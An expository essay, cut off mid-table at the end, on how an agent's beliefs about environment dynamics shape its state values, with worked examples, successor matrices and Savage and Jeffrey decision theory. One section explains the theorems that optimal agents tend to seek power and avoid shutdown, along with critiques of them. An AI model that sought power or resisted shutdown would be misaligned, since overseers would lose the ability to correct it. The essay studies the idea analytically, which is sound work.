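# How an agent's beliefs about environment dynamics become part of its preferences over states

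## Rewards, transition models and the value of a state

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn which actions bring them the most reward), an agent's preferences between states of the world depend on both what it cares about for its own sake and what it believes will happen next. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she believes it makes flu less likely. If she lost that belief, she would no longer want the vaccine, but she would want to stay healthy just as much as before.

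So when Miriam ranks "vaccinated" above "unvaccinated", her ranking contains a belief about vaccines. Many other preferences also contain beliefs, including preferences between job offers or chess positions.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for separating such a preference into its parts. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. The *reward function*, r, assigns a number to each state (or to each action in each state) for how much the agent cares about it for its own sake. Miriam's reward function assigns a large negative number to "has flu" and zero to "vaccinated". The *transition model*, P, represents the agent's beliefs about dynamics, including Miriam's beliefs about what vaccines do. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state.

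A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The *state value*, V, is the reward of a state plus the discounted reward the agent expects to follow from it.

The states, the actions, r, P and γ together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If earlier events also matter, the modeller has to include them in the state. Protection from a flu vaccine fades, for example, so a careful model of Miriam would need states like "vaccinated eight months ago".

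Economists and computer scientists both use this framework to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two literatures and set out the mathematics they share, with β where most of reinforcement learning has γ. The value of starting in state s and following policy π is

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

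where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and E_π is the average over all the futures that might unfold under π, weighted by their probability according to P. The state value V(s) is the highest number that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

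Reading from the inside out:

- P(s′|s,a) is the probability, as the agent sees it, that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.
- The sum runs over every possible next state and weights the value of each by its probability. The result is the average value of wherever the agent expects to land.
- γ shrinks that average, because it lies one step in the future.
- r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, before any consequences.
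- The maximum picks the action with the highest total. The best policy takes that action in every state.

Although V appears on both sides of the equation, r, P and γ determine it uniquely. One can compute it by starting with any guess at V, putting it into the right-hand side, and taking the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the same V from any starting point.

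Textbooks often use P for the true probabilities of the environment. When the question is about preferences, P has to stand for the agent's beliefs, because the agent plans with those beliefs whether or not they are right.

To illustrate the equation, suppose that flu has a reward of −100, the injection a reward of −1 (for the sore arm) and everything else 0, with γ = 0.9. Miriam puts her chance of flu this winter at 20% without the vaccine and 10% with it, and she looks no further ahead than the winter. Being vaccinated then has a value of 0.9 × 0.1 × (−100) = −9, and being unvaccinated a value of −18. One step earlier, at the clinic, having the injection is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −9.1 and going home is worth 0.9 × (−18) = −16.2, so she has the injection.

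Now suppose she reads something that convinces her the vaccine does nothing. The 10% becomes 20%, and both states now have a value of −18. Getting the injection is worth −17.2 and going home is worth −16.2, so she goes home, even though her reward function has not changed.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, don't discount future rewards. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. They define the value of a state as the total amount by which the rewards expected from there on exceed, or fall short of, the best average that any policy achieves. As with discounting, r represents what the person wants for its own sake, and V also accounts for where each state is likely to lead.

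### Three things called utility

The word "utility" causes a lot of confusion because writers use it for different things. Rawat and Rust call r the "reward or utility function", which is common in economics. In that usage, being vaccinated has no utility for Miriam. Many artificial intelligence courses instead use "the utility of a state" to mean V, so being vaccinated has more utility than being unvaccinated (−9 against −18) as long as she trusts the vaccine.

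Decision theorists often use the term in yet another sense, for a number assigned to a complete outcome, after which nothing is left to happen. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use a version of this in which the outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, and between gambles over histories, and deliberately leave the environment out of the definition. The environment affects which histories can happen and how likely each one is, but not which are better.

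This can reverse a ranking. Miriam's utility function over histories ranks skipping the injection and staying well above having it and staying well, because skipping it spares her a sore arm. Her state values, however, rank "vaccinated" above "unvaccinated". The two rankings are consistent because a history already includes how the winter went, while the value of a state depends on her beliefs about how it will go.

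Utility over histories has a classical justification in a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
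- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Then there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

To get from u to rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Put the same opening step t in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step. (A factor of 1, meaning no shrinkage, is allowed.) Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when one can write their utility as

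$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. This has the shape of the Bellman equation without the transition probabilities and without the maximum. Neither is needed, because in a finished history there is nothing left to predict or to choose. Put P and the choice of action back in, and the result is a state value.

Reward and utility over complete outcomes are therefore closely related, though it is not always possible to convert one into the other. Armstrong (2018) shows in *Utility versus Reward function* that for an agent with a known, finite number of steps ahead of it, every utility function over worlds has a matching reward function that leads to the same policies, and the reverse. The conversion builds the rewards from the utility the agent would expect under some fixed policy. It can fail when the number of steps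 is infinite. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B, and the fixed policy is certain to choose B eventually. Expected utility under that policy is always 0, so every reward is 0, and the rewards give the agent no reason to keep choosing A. Armstrong's conversion also uses the agent's own probabilities, so a reward function made this way can already contain the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences.

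None of these numbers means much alone. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning until someone specifies how rewards add up and which preferences the totals stand for. Two utility functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank everything in the same order. For Miriam's two state values, then, it matters only that one is higher than the other, not that both are negative.

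An agent's preferences over states rank them by state value, so the agent prefers s to s′ when V(s) is greater than V(s′). This ranking predicts which state the agent would choose if it could pick its next one. Ranking the same states by reward would imply that Miriam is indifferent between being vaccinated and not, even though she is on her way to the clinic.

de Font-Reaulx proposes a slightly different measure, which credits a state only with the difference it makes. The value of an outcome is its own reward plus its impact on other outcomes, where impact is the expected value if the outcome occurs minus the expected value if it does not. Without discounting, vaccination scores −10 − (−20) = +10 for Miriam. For someone already immune to flu it scores zero, because flu is off the table either way. The Bellman value of "vaccinated" depends only on how likely flu is from there, and takes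 no account of how likely it would have been otherwise. Both measures need the same two ingredients, a reward function and a model of what leads to what.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

Philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone wrote it as an equation. In "Concerning Moral Sentiment", an appendix to his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume writes: "This is an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object." Hume thinks that every such chain of reasons must stop at something people want for its own sake.

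In current terms, avoiding pain is the man's *terminal* goal, which he wants for its own sake, and exercise is an *instrumental* goal, which he wants for what he believes it leads to. Only terminal goals need to go into r, because instrumental goals appear in V once the agent combines r with P.

Health may be valued both for itself and as a means to other things. Hume adds that the man might also want his health because he needs it for his work, and want the work for money and the money for pleasure. Someone who enjoys feeling well could give all these answers and still value health a little for itself. The distinction is between sources of value, and one state can have value from both.

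*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an essay by the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, works through a similar case numerically. A man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death, and he believes she will survive with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utility is therefore 0.9 for giving her penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try just as hard to keep it away from her. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a fixed utility function, instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs about facts.

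The essay also raises a puzzle. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would, in tears, let her die. The puzzle is whether this makes her survival a merely instrumental goal, since he wants it only on condition that nothing terrible follows. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by treating "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome with its own utility. But a model in which actions lead straight to final outcomes has no intermediate steps, and so no instrumental values. They return when the model represents how one event leads to another, as a Markov decision process does. There, the state in which the sister lives keeps its high reward, but its value falls sharply because of what comes next.

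Beliefs cannot produce a preference on their own. Hume observes that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means. Likewise, in the Bellman equation, if every action in every state earns the same reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ) under any transition model. The agent would then have no preference among states, however detailed its knowledge of the environment.

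A finished ranking does not show where it came from. As de Font-Reaulx points out, a utility function in the economist's sense can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which this matters in practice. An AI assistant that learns Alice's tastes from her choices sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She would rank the two dishes in this order whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or would much rather have ice cream but is thinking of her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

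In the Bellman equation, V mixes taste and belief. The reward r(s,a) is taste, but the next term multiplies probabilities, which are beliefs, by the values of later states, which contain rewards too. The gap between Miriam's −9 and −18 would widen if she disliked flu more or trusted the vaccine more. Even in a town with one bridge and one ferry, a change in P alone can reorder a list of states. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey built theories of decision that separate taste from belief in different ways.

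## How a transition model turns rewards into a ranking of states

A traveller in a town wants to reach a goal across a river. She can go to the bridge or the ferry, each of which leads to the goal with some probability and otherwise to a dead end. The episode ends at either the goal or the dead end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, all other states give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

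In Model 1, the traveller believes that the bridge leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and the ferry with probability 0.5. The Bellman equation then gives her state values, working back from the end:

- V(goal) = 1 and V(dead end) = 0, because nothing follows either of them.
- V(bridge) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72.
- V(ferry) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.
- V(town) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, because the better action is to go to the bridge.

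Model 2 is the same except that the traveller believes the bridge leads to the goal with probability only 0.2, perhaps because she has heard about a flood.

| State | Reward | Value in Model 1 | Value in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Town | 0 | 0.648 | 0.405 |
| Ferry | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Model 1 she prefers the bridge to the town and the town to the ferry. In Model 2 this order reverses, although the rewards are the same. The ferry moves from fourth place to second even though its own value does not change.

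The values of the two crossings differ by V(bridge) − V(ferry) = 0.9 × (p − 0.5), where p is the probability that the bridge leads to the goal. If the goal paid 10 instead of 1, the difference would be ten times as large but have the same sign. So, if she wants to reach the goal, her preference between bridge and ferry depends only on which she thinks is more likely to lead there. As p falls, the ranking changes three times. The town drops below the ferry at about 0.56, the bridge drops below the ferry at 0.5, and the bridge drops below the town at 0.45. If her belief changed from 0.8 to 0.6, two of her values would fall but the ranking would stay the same.

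### Value as reward weighted by visits

For a fixed policy, one can write the dependence of V on beliefs as a single formula. Once the policy is fixed, the transition model reduces to one square table P, whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state from s. Write the rewards as a column r and the values as a column V. With no choice of action left, the Bellman equation becomes

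$$V = r + \gamma P V$$

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and so

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the formula in this way and reads it as a split of value into the dynamics of the environment and the reward. To see what the inverse contains, one can expand it as a sum, as Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, does for a more general kind of discounting:

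$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in s′ exactly t steps after starting in s. Multiplying each of these probabilities by γᵗ and summing over all t gives the expected discounted number of visits to s′. The *successor matrix*, M, contains this number for every pair of states. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced it so that learning systems would treat two states as similar when similar states follow them.

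Here is the successor matrix for Model 1 under the policy of taking the bridge. Each row is a starting state.

| From | Town | Bridge | Ferry | Goal | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.162 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Ferry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of a state is its row multiplied by the rewards, V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′). Because only the goal has a reward, the goal column is the list of state values. The traveller visits each state at most once, so no entry exceeds 1, but in other environments entries can be well above 1. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the example of an agent that moves randomly around a grid. From one square, it expects 5.97 discounted visits to a nearby square and 0.16 to a more distant one.

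M contains no rewards, so an agent can reuse it when the rewards change. Suppose the reward at the dead end became −1 because the traveller would have to spend the night there. The same table gives V(bridge) = 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 and V(ferry) = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Storing M therefore lets the agent reuse past planning, but the stored M becomes out of date when the dynamics change.

M is not fully separate from the rewards, because it depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the rewards. If the traveller came to love ferries, so that the ferry state had a reward of 1, the table above would still give the town a value of 0.648, because the policy used to compute it never visits the ferry state. But going to the ferry would be worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.45) = 1.305. One has to find the best policy from both r and P before M gives the right state values.

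### When beliefs do not affect the ranking

If γ = 0, the formula reduces to V = r, so the traveller ranks the goal first and is indifferent between all other states, whatever she believes about bridges.

Beliefs also don't affect the ranking when the next-state probabilities are the same from every state. Suppose a lottery sets a person's circumstances each morning, regardless of the day before. However far ahead she looks, the future adds the same amount to every state, so V(s) = r(s) + a constant. Her beliefs about the lottery change the constant, which shifts the value of every state equally and leaves her preferences between states unchanged. This still holds if she can choose between several lotteries, provided that the same lotteries are available in every state and choosing a given one reduces her reward by the same amount in each state.

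The discount factor γ limits how much beliefs about transitions can change the ranking of states. The futures that follow two states can differ in value by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If the two states' own rewards differ by more than that, no transition model can rank the lower-reward state higher. At γ = 0.1 the limit is a ninth of the gap, so beliefs can change the order of two states only if their rewards are fairly close. At γ = 0.9 the limit is nine times the gap. No two rewards differ by that much, so the limit doesn't rule out any reversal.

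### How a short reward function gives a long table

Chess has a simple reward function: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end. The table of state values has an entry for every position, far more than anyone could write down, and moving one pawn by one square can change a position's value from a win to a draw. Most of what players learn about the game, such as that a queen is worth more than a rook or that the king should castle early, describes patterns in this table that usually have exceptions and are not part of the reward function.

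In chess, the transition model includes how the opponent replies. A trap that works only on beginners therefore raises a position's value against a beginner and may lower it against a grandmaster, even though the position and the reward for winning are the same.

There is a limit to how complicated this can make a table of values. Let L(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. One way to print V is to write down r, P and γ and attach a program that solves the Bellman equation to as many decimal places as required. The solver is the same for every problem, so if c is its length,

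$$L(V) \le L(r, P, \gamma) + c$$

In this sense, the table for perfect play in chess is hardly more complex than the rules of chess, though it is very long and takes a lot of computation to produce. The bound does not include running time, and a program that worked through every position would be too slow to use in a timed game. This is why players need rules of thumb even though the rules of the game determine the value of every position.

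Outside games, P may be very complicated, so a person who wants only a few simple things can still have complicated preferences between jobs or medical treatments.

It does not follow that intricate state values always come from a simple reward function. Pitis proves that for any table of optimal utilities that meets certain conditions of rationality, and any γ below 1, there is a reward function that reproduces it:

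$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, E[U^*(s')]$$

Here U* is the utility of acting optimally, and the average is over next states. Take Model 1's values and attribute them to a traveller who believes Model 2. The formula gives the bridge a reward of 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, so she expects the bridge to fail but enjoys being on it. With enough such rewards, one for every state if necessary, any table at all can have a reward function as complicated as itself. (Pitis also shows that the match can fail for plans that are not optimal. In an example with three paths along a cliff, walking the high path forever is better than walking the middle path forever, but the matching rewards reverse the two.)

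### Are human values mostly derived?

Whether a person's many preferences come from a few basic ones therefore depends on the person and can't be determined from the mathematics alone. De Font-Reaulx argues that in humans they largely do. People value fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, national holidays, the survival of tigers and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. These have nothing obvious in common, and AI safety researchers widely assume that human values are irreducibly complex. If they are, it would be hard to learn someone's values by watching her, because most possible outcomes never come up in her life. An observer would see a small sample of her values and have no principle for inferring the rest.

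The argument against this starts from how well people guess each other's preferences. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. One can know this without having seen the cousin run away from a scorpion, because one can safely assume that almost anybody wants to stay unhurt and believes that scorpions sting. Statistics can sometimes predict preferences too, as when a music service recommends a band from the tastes of other listeners, but they are little help in predicting preferences about a new technology or a catastrophe that has never happened.

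For an outcome o, the measure that gave Miriam's vaccination a score of +10 is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where the x's are the outcomes that o affects, and

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

The symbol ¬ means "not". Since the probabilities of x and not-x add up to 1, this simplifies to a product:

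$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big] \times \big[P(x|o) - P(x|\neg o)\big]$$

The left bracket measures how much x matters, and the right bracket measures how much o changes the probability of x. For the traveller, if o is standing at the bridge rather than at the ferry and x is reaching the goal, then without discounting the impact is 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3 under Model 1 and 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3 under Model 2. The left bracket can also depend on beliefs, because V(x) may depend on what x leads to.

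de Font-Reaulx offers this as a simple version and adds some refinements. The probabilities should describe what would happen if someone brought o about, not what one would infer on learning that o was true. (People in hospital are more likely to be ill, but going to visit a friend there does not mean that the visitor was ill all along.) The formula also needs some care about what goes into the sum. If a vaccine prevents flu and avoiding flu saves a week's wages, the value of avoiding flu already includes the wages. Listing the wages again as a separate effect of the vaccine would count them twice.

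How much this simplifies human values depends on how few the basic values are, and de Font-Reaulx does not estimate their number. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values in a common currency. This supports the idea that people derive some values from others, but it is about equally consistent with ten basic values and ten thousand. The simplest short list would be pleasure and pain, but de Font-Reaulx considers them empirically implausible as the basis of all reward.

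The scorpion is also a favourable example, because nearly everyone shares both the basic value and the belief. To predict someone's derived values, an observer needs her transition model as well as her reward function. A person's full model of the world is long, but the observer already has most of it, because people agree about what scorpions, fires and broken legs lead to. Given P, a description of V only has to add r and γ. Prediction gets harder where people's models differ (someone who smokes may believe that it is harmless) and where they care about particular things for their own sake, as a Liverpool supporter may care about Liverpool scoring. If most human values turned out to be of this last kind, knowing how the world works would do little to shorten a list of them.

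### Averaging over reward functions

The town example fixes the goal's reward and varies the dynamics. One can instead fix the dynamics and vary the reward function to find out which states are valuable for most purposes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to test the claim that artificial agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, because both are useful for almost anything.

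They define the POWER of a state as the average value an optimal agent gets from it, over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[\,V_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

V_R(s) is the value of state s for an agent with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the present state's reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step average.

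Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ per step on average, so that state has a POWER of ½. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With three states to choose from, the average is ¾. States that lead to more options rank higher here, even though no one has specified what the agent wants.

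Suppose the goal and the dead end in the traveller example last forever instead of ending the episode. The bridge and the ferry then each have a POWER of ½, because the traveller has no choices left once she gets there. The town's POWER is slightly higher, approaching 0.55 as γ approaches 1, because there she can still pick the crossing that suits her rewards. Models 1 and 2 give the same POWER values, since an agent with random rewards is as likely to want the dead end as the goal. But a traveller who wants to reach the goal and believes Model 1 ranks the bridge above the town, and gives up her choice of crossing to get closer to the goal. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an essay explaining the result, Turner makes this point about money, which people acquire to spend, not to hoard forever.

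The main theorems count the ways of reassigning a reward function's numbers to different states, and do not need random rewards. Suppose state A offers everything that state B offers, up to a relabelling of states, and more. For any reward function that makes B more valuable, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes A more valuable. The reassignments that favour B therefore never outnumber those that favour A. In this sense, states with more options have at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

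Related theorems cover what optimal agents do when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues consider the video game Pac-Man with its dynamics but without its score. A player who touches a ghost stays in a "game over" state permanently, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other states and stay in one of them. Most reward functions assign a higher reward to at least one of those states than to "game over", so most optimal policies avoid the ghosts. In a similar example from the essay, a tic-tac-toe player has five moves that end the game immediately and one that leaves five final positions open. If rewards are random and the player is patient enough, the move that continues the game is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each of the others is optimal for 10%.

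These results depend heavily on the transition model. Someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if she owns a jet that can take off from her garden. The results also depend on which rewards are likely. The essay describes an environment where, under a skewed distribution of rewards, about 91% of reward functions favour going straight to a state with no further choices.

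In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not predict much, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. POWER does not predict whether a traveller will choose the bridge or the ferry.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms used here, his reward function has large penalties along the route to the money. An average over reward functions is a poor guide to the behavior of an agent with such penalties. Thorstad argues that predictions of AI catastrophe need a much stronger claim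 than that power is useful, namely that many agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Counting every reassignment of rewards equally is also a questionable way to decide what "most" goals are like. Nearly all reassignments of the Pac-Man score would give points to screens without any pattern, and no designer would choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

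Turner later became much more critical of how the result bears on AI, and in May 2023 added a note to the essay calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", with a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe an agent that has R as its goal and plans perfectly to maximise it. When engineers train a neural network, they use reward as a signal for adjusting its parameters, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal or plan to get it. The calculations of V and POWER still hold, but applying them to a trained system requires knowing what the system values and believes, and the reward function used in training does not determine either.

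## How decision theory separates belief from taste, and where the separation fails

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, separates belief from taste by attaching them to different things. Probabilities attach to *states of nature*, which are facts outside the agent's control, such as whether a bridge is passable. Utilities attach to *consequences*, which are what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state of nature, and the agent prefers act f to act g when

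$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The traveller's possible consequences are the goal, with utility 1, and the dead end, with utility 0. Ignoring discounting, which would only rescale the numbers, going to the bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 in Model 1 and 0.2 in Model 2. The news about the flood changes P but not u, so the separation works here.

Savage derives the probabilities from choices. If the traveller would rather bet on the bridge being passable than on the ferry running, for the same prize, she must think the first event is more likely. This inference works only if her choice between the two bets does not depend on the prize and her ranking of the consequences does not depend on which event occurs, which are two of Savage's seven postulates. An agent who satisfies all seven has exactly one probability function, and her utility function is unique except for its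 zero point and unit.

### Small worlds

The method needs consequences whose value does not depend on anything still uncertain, and everyday choices rarely have them. Savage gives the example of Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. How much he will value each option depends on later events, though all three look certain. The convertible makes up for its fragility only if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he is hoping for, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill. Savage calls a simplified problem like this a *small world*, and the full set of Jones's uncertainties the *grand world*. He writes that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act." In reinforcement learning terms, the convertible has a state value, which the simplified problem treats as a reward.

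Suppose the traveller thinks the river will flood with probability 0.2. The bridge leads to the goal with probability 0.9 if the river stays calm and 0.4 if it floods, which averages to the 0.8 of Model 1. She is offered two tickets. The first puts her at the bridge if the river floods and at the dead end if it doesn't, so it gets her to the goal with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The second puts her at the bridge only if the river stays calm, so it gets her there with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. She therefore values the second ticket nine times as highly as the first. An observer who treats "at the bridge" as a prize of fixed worth will conclude that she gives a flood a probability of 0.1.

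Savage derives the general formula for this mistaken probability, Q. For an event B and two prizes h and g,

$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

With the bridge as h and the dead end as g, this is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.1. Q obeys all the laws of probability. Combined with the average worth of each prize (0.8 for the bridge), it also reproduces every choice the traveller makes in the small world: 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.08, and 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. The utilities are right and the whole error is in the beliefs, which Savage found somewhat surprising. Her choices can satisfy all seven postulates, so the observer gets no warning. (The postulates also require events that one can divide very finely, but a spinning pointer could supply those.)

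Adding the ferry as a third prize would expose the problem. If the ferry gets her across with probability 0.5 whatever the river does, she ranks the bridge above the ferry overall but below it in a flood. This violates the postulate that her ranking of consequences must not depend on the event.

Q equals P when the average difference in worth between the prizes is the same whichever event occurs. Numbers drawn from a drum usually meet this condition because they have no bearing on how useful a car is. Savage could not find a general test for the condition that worked without knowledge of the grand world. He thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he called the lack of a test "ground for caution". The risk seems much greater than he thought when the events are intermediate states, such as floods, prices and illnesses. These are worth having beliefs about largely because they change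 what other things lead to. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though many of his successors apply it everywhere.

### State-dependent utility

The traveller's tickets also illustrate a more general problem. If the worth of a consequence can vary with the state of nature, her choices fix only the product of probability and utility, up to a common scale. All three of these readings fit the tickets, with the dead end at 0 throughout:

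| Probability of flood | Worth of bridge in a flood | Worth of bridge in calm | Product in a flood | Product in calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also fit if the worth of the bridge were adjusted to match. In the last row, she thinks a flood is as likely as not, but being at the bridge is worth nine times as much to her when the river is calm. She might believe that the bridge is less likely to get her across in a flood, or she might hate crossing high water, and the tickets don't show which.

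Savage's theorem yields a single probability function only if we assume that each consequence is worth the same in every state. This assumption is about taste, and choices between acts can't confirm it. Even with the assumption, Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* points out that the probability function is unique only relative to a chosen form of representation. For example, multiplying every probability by 10 leaves the ranking of acts by weighted sum unchanged. That example is harmless because everyone can agree that probabilities should add up to 1. The assumption about taste is much less obvious, since a bridge may not be worth the same in a flood as in dry weather.

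### Desirability

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), does not try to keep belief out of the things an agent values. As Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe the contrast, Jeffrey's model has no consequences, and both probability and utility belong to the same propositions. The *desirability* of a proposition A is

$$D(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,u(w)$$

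where each w is a complete way things might turn out. The desirability of "I take the bridge" is 0.8 for the traveller in Model 1 and 0.2 in Model 2, again without discounting. Jeffrey would therefore expect her preferences between propositions to change when she hears about the flood.

Desirability resembles a state value but treats the agent's own choices differently. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

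$$D(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Suppose that in Model 1 the traveller thinks she will take the bridge with probability 5/9 and the ferry with probability 4/9. The desirability of "I take one or the other" is then 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3. The Bellman equation would give the town 0.8, because it uses only the value of the better crossing, the bridge. The two figures are equal only if she is certain to take the bridge. Desirability in this sense measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and news that she is about to cross the river is less welcome if she might take the ferry.

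*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two theories, favours Jeffrey's for two reasons. First, Savage's agent has to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, even "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't". In Savage's theory, the traveller would have to rank "reach the goal if the bridge has collapsed, and the dead end if it is standing". Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions she considers possible. Second, Jeffrey's agent can have beliefs about her own actions, whereas Savage's agent assigns probabilities only to states of nature.

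In the version of the theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so there are no complete outcomes w. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (abramdemski, 2020) defends this version partly because people can always add detail to a world they are imagining. If that is right, every desirability is an average over more specific possibilities, and none depends on taste alone. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replies that an agent can keep an ordinary utility function over everyday things such as people, and learn physics as a more detailed model of how those things behave.

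### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, even a complete ranking of propositions can fit several pairs of probability and desirability. Here are the traveller's beliefs in Model 1, as P, and a rival set, P′:

| What happens | P | P′ |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then goal | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Bridge, then dead end | 1/9 | 2/9 |
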